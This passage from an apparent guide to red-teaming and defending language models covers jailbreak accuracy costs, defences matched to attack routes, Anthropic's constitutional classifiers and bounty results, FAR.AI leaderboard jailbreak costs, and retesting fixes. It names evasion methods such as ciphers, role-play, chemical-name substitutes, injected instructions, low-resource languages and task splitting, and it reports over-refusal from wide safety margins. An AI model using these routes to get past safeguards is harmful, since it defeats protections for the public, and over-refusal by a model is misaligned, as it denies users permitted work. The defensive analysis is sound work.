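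Jailbreaks still reduce a model's performance somewhat on harder work. Across the models Zhu and colleagues tested, the average loss was 12.0% on questions that mostly tested recall and 21.8% on those that needed the most reasoning. The loss was 40% in a preliminary test of an agent carrying out a longer task. An older Anthropic result falls between those of the two studies. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, two jailbreaks that broke up the request and disguised the reply cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

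All three sets of results use harmless questions, and nobody knows how well they carry over to harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested only Anthropic's models. Even so, they are right to advise against relying on jailbreaks to make a model's answers too poor to be useful, because an attacker needs only one method that barely lowers answer quality, and both studies found some. The phishing failure in the table used ordinary English, so the quality of the answer probably hardly suffered.

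A red team can measure how much its own jailbreaks reduce accuracy in the same way. It asks the model 50 harmless questions with known answers, both normally and in the disguise that worked. If the model gets 45 right normally and 40 right in disguise, the tax is 5/45, or 11%, and the team has little reason to rank the failure lower for poor accuracy.

### Matching defences to routes

Before choosing a defence, the team should find out which layer failed. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) divides safeguards into four checkpoints, one each for the literal wording and the intent of the input and of the output. Each of its 13 test techniques targets one checkpoint. The Malay poem, for example, probably got past a check on the request's wording, but the model then wrote out a method openly, so a better check on replies might have been enough.

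| Defence | Routes it suits best | Cost to honest users | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader refusal training | Role-play, unusual wording | Refusals of fiction and games | Disguises unlike those in training |
| Safe partial answers | False identities, requests with innocent uses | Vaguer answers for real experts | Pieces that add up over several replies |
| Monitors that read the whole conversation | Escalation, false history, coded replies | Blocks on nearby subjects | Work split across accounts or companies |
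| Monitors as multilingual as the model | Languages and encodings | Blocks on ordinary foreign text or code | Slang and encodings it hasn't learned |
| Marking untrusted text | Planted files | Ignored instructions that the user wanted followed | Files the user wrote |
| Limits on tools | Planted files, coding agents | Extra confirmations, unfinished tasks | Harm done by the text itself |
| Action against accounts | Repeated attempts, split tasks | Bans on innocent people | New accounts and rival models |

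**Broader refusal training** adds disguised requests to the examples that teach a model to refuse. The developer should also add harmless stories, translations and role-play. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse the style instead of the harmful request, as Claude v1.3 seems to have done with role-play.

Training alone has left models vulnerable to many jailbreaks. In an automated test that Anthropic reported in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only 14% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, many based on the most effective attacks of the time. Training against single prompts also transfers poorly to conversations, as the circuit-breaker results showed.

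In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave discusses its jailbreak tests. Models refused almost every request that openly stated a malicious purpose, but with a jailbreak added, those requests got through almost as easily as technical questions with no stated purpose. This gap looks easy to narrow. Developers may have decided that attackers will leave out the motive. But people do reveal their motives over a long project, so training models to notice stated motives inside a jailbreak could still help.

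**Safe partial answers** give a model an alternative to refusing or fully complying. OpenAI trains its models to give whatever help is safe, so someone who asks how to make explosives might get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and some safety advice. A real expert still gets an answer, though a less specific one than they wanted.

The usual attack success rate is a poor measure of this defence, because a judge that looks for a cheerful opening will count the pyrotechnician example as a successful attack. FAR.AI instead checks whether the reply really complies, whether it serves the attacker's goal, and how many points it covers on a rubric written for that goal. The fraudster in the earlier example could still collect a login page, an email and a web form in separate replies, each safe on its own.

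**Monitors that read the whole conversation** can connect those pieces if they come from one chat. They can also read the model's written reasoning, if there is any. If Gleave could have only one defence, he would choose this and make the model reason before it answers. He says FAR.AI can usually jailbreak a model but finds it hard to stop the model from discussing the harmful plan in its reasoning. Reading the reasoning doesn't help if a product's fast mode skips it.

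**A monitor as multilingual as the model** needs training examples in the languages and encodings the model understands. In the agent tests, two filters had almost no effect in Telugu. Decoding text before filtering helps only with disguises the filter's makers expected.

A probe on the model's own activations avoids part of the problem, but Gleave warns that the probe and the model's refusals can fail together because they depend on the same activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Both could be true, because the researchers compared the probe with a classifier, not with the model's refusals.

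### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The best-documented monitors are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The constitution is a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. In the first paper on the method (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a model uses the rules to write thousands of harmful and harmless examples. Software then translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples, and the researchers train the classifiers on the results. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

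The first version checked inputs and outputs separately, and the 2026 version checks them together. Its probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. The system then combines the scores from the probe and the classifier.

| Test | Effort | Attacks that worked | Refusals and computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, private bounty | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | None answered all ten questions | Too many refusals and too expensive for normal use |
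| Improved version, automated test, 2025 | 10,000 generated prompts | 4.4%, compared with 86% unprotected | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points, computing up 23.7% |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Four passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak | Not measured |
| Production version, 2026 | 1,736 hours, about 198,000 attempts | One high-risk jailbreak, none universal | 0.05% of traffic refused, about 1% more computing |

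The 4.4% comes from prompts that software generated in advance, so it doesn't include attackers who learn from refusals. The public demonstration did include such attackers, and the classifiers blocked them for five days before people got through with ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for chemical names and injected instructions. Participants could use an automated grader to check whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker couldn't do. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could have updated them or investigated the most persistent users.

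A high-risk jailbreak in the 2026 tests was one that answered more than five of the eight questions at a minimum level of detail. Testers found one in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. For the older design, they found 13 in 695,000, or 0.019 per thousand. The difference could be due to chance. At the older rate, we would expect about 3.7 jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The tests also used different models and slightly different questions. The evidence that the new design is much harder to break is therefore weaker than the evidence that it is much cheaper to run.

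Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the older design, as rebuilt for the 2026 comparison, refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the change of design seems to account for a drop of about a third. Two intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one. Still, 0.05% is low, about one request in 2,000, and some of those requests presumably should have been refused.

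Automated attacks have also beaten strong monitors, including the classifiers on Anthropic's deployed models, as Zhu and colleagues found.

FAR.AI's tests from July 2026 allow a comparison between companies. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 guided by an expert. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 combinations. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $58 for all the domains tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone.

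According to Gleave, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted biological requests much better than chemical, nuclear or explosives ones. Their developers seem to have known how to block dangerous requests but applied those protections only to biology. FAR.AI's test left out attacks that adapt to each refusal. A determined expert can still jailbreak OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, though it takes weeks. Both companies have released newer models since the test.

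None of this would protect the invented assistant against phishing requests. The company would need a constitution that covers fraud, with rules that distinguish a fake bank page from the real login pages that web developers routinely build.

### The cost of a wide safety margin

A company that can't draw such a line accurately can block everything near it. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5, blocking almost all biology questions and passing them to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). When Gleave asked Fable 5 how brewers ferment sake, the question went to the weaker model.

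In August 2026, Anthropic cut these transfers by about 85% by rewriting the rules to spell out harmless uses and retraining the classifier. People asking about symptoms or lab results should notice the difference, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no rate, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser threshold for flagging requests.

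Gleave doubts that wide margins can work for computer security, because malicious code that hides deep in a computer closely resembles an ordinary driver, and programmers are some of the AI companies' best customers. A wide margin against phishing would have the same problem, because phishing pages resemble ordinary login pages.

### Files, tools and accounts

**Marking untrusted text** means recording where each part of the input came from, so that the model and later checks can treat a stranger's email differently from the user's request. Attackers can forge labels inside the text more easily than a record that the software keeps separately. The assistant could still misread the email, but a check could refuse to send data if the instruction to send it came from text marked as external. The marking also has to be turned on, and Microsoft's fix for Outlook left that to the customer.

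**Limits on tools** reduce the damage when the model follows a planted instruction. While the assistant summarizes permit applications, the software can turn off the assistant's email access or ask the employee to confirm each message. Microsoft's patches for Copilot worked similarly, by blocking particular ways for data to leave. But if the assistant asks for confirmation too often, employees will start clicking "yes" without reading. Tool limits also don't stop a fraudster who uploads a half-finished phishing email and wants only the missing paragraphs.

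**Action against accounts** is the main defence against people who keep trying, and it can catch someone who splits a task over several weeks. Gleave considers bans currently weak. Anthropic blocks accounts based in China, but everyone he knows there has one because resellers sell replacements cheaply. He suggests a minimum deposit, which wouldn't require proof of identity. If users forfeited a $50 deposit each time an account was banned for ten flagged attempts, 100 such attempts would cost them $500. That might deter the student with a forum prompt, but probably not a state-linked team, and it would also exclude honest people who can't spare $50.

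Of the three ranked failures, the company might address the phishing kit and the threat first. It could check the whole coding session for the phishing kit, and check replies together with the uploaded chat history for the threat. The permit poem can wait for the next round of refusal training, because fixing it sooner would mean testing a new filter on Malay verse to block an answer that doesn't work.

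### Retesting after a fix

Engineers can make almost any reported prompt fail by blocking a phrase in it, but Mindgard and Måløy both found that a small change in wording may get past the block. A retest therefore needs several sets of prompts.

Suppose three engineers each propose a fix for the phishing kit. The first four rows of the table show successful attacks, and the last row shows harmless requests that the product refused.

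| Test set | Before | Fix A | Fix B | Fix C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original prompts | 12 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Reworded by new testers | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| In Malay and Tamil | 13 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| By role-play or uploaded file | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Harmless web development | 1 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 4 of 80 | 51 of 80 |

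Fix A stops all the original prompts but barely changes the other results, so it probably blocks a phrase. Fix C makes the coding agent useless. Fix B is the best of the three, although one of the original prompts still works. Its four refusals of harmless requests could be due to chance, so the team should test a few hundred more harmless requests before release.

People who haven't seen the fix should write the reworded prompts, and the engineers shouldn't see those prompts before the retest. *Constitutional Classifiers++* took a similar approach, comparing classifiers only on jailbreaks from red-teamers whose work had never gone into the training data. A team with few testers can give half of its existing prompts to the engineers and keep the rest for the retest.

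After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it isn't evidence about reworded versions. But Anthropic also gave the new safeguards to US government researchers to test, and they judged both the old and new safeguards to be extremely strong.

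The team should run the retest on the finished product, because a good classifier can still fail if the software around it has a bug. During the prototype bounty, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that more classifier training wouldn't have fixed. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

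The team should keep every set, including the harmless requests, and rerun them whenever the company changes the model, a monitor or the system prompt. Persuasion prompts worked much more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, so a fix that worked in one version may need to be retested in the next.
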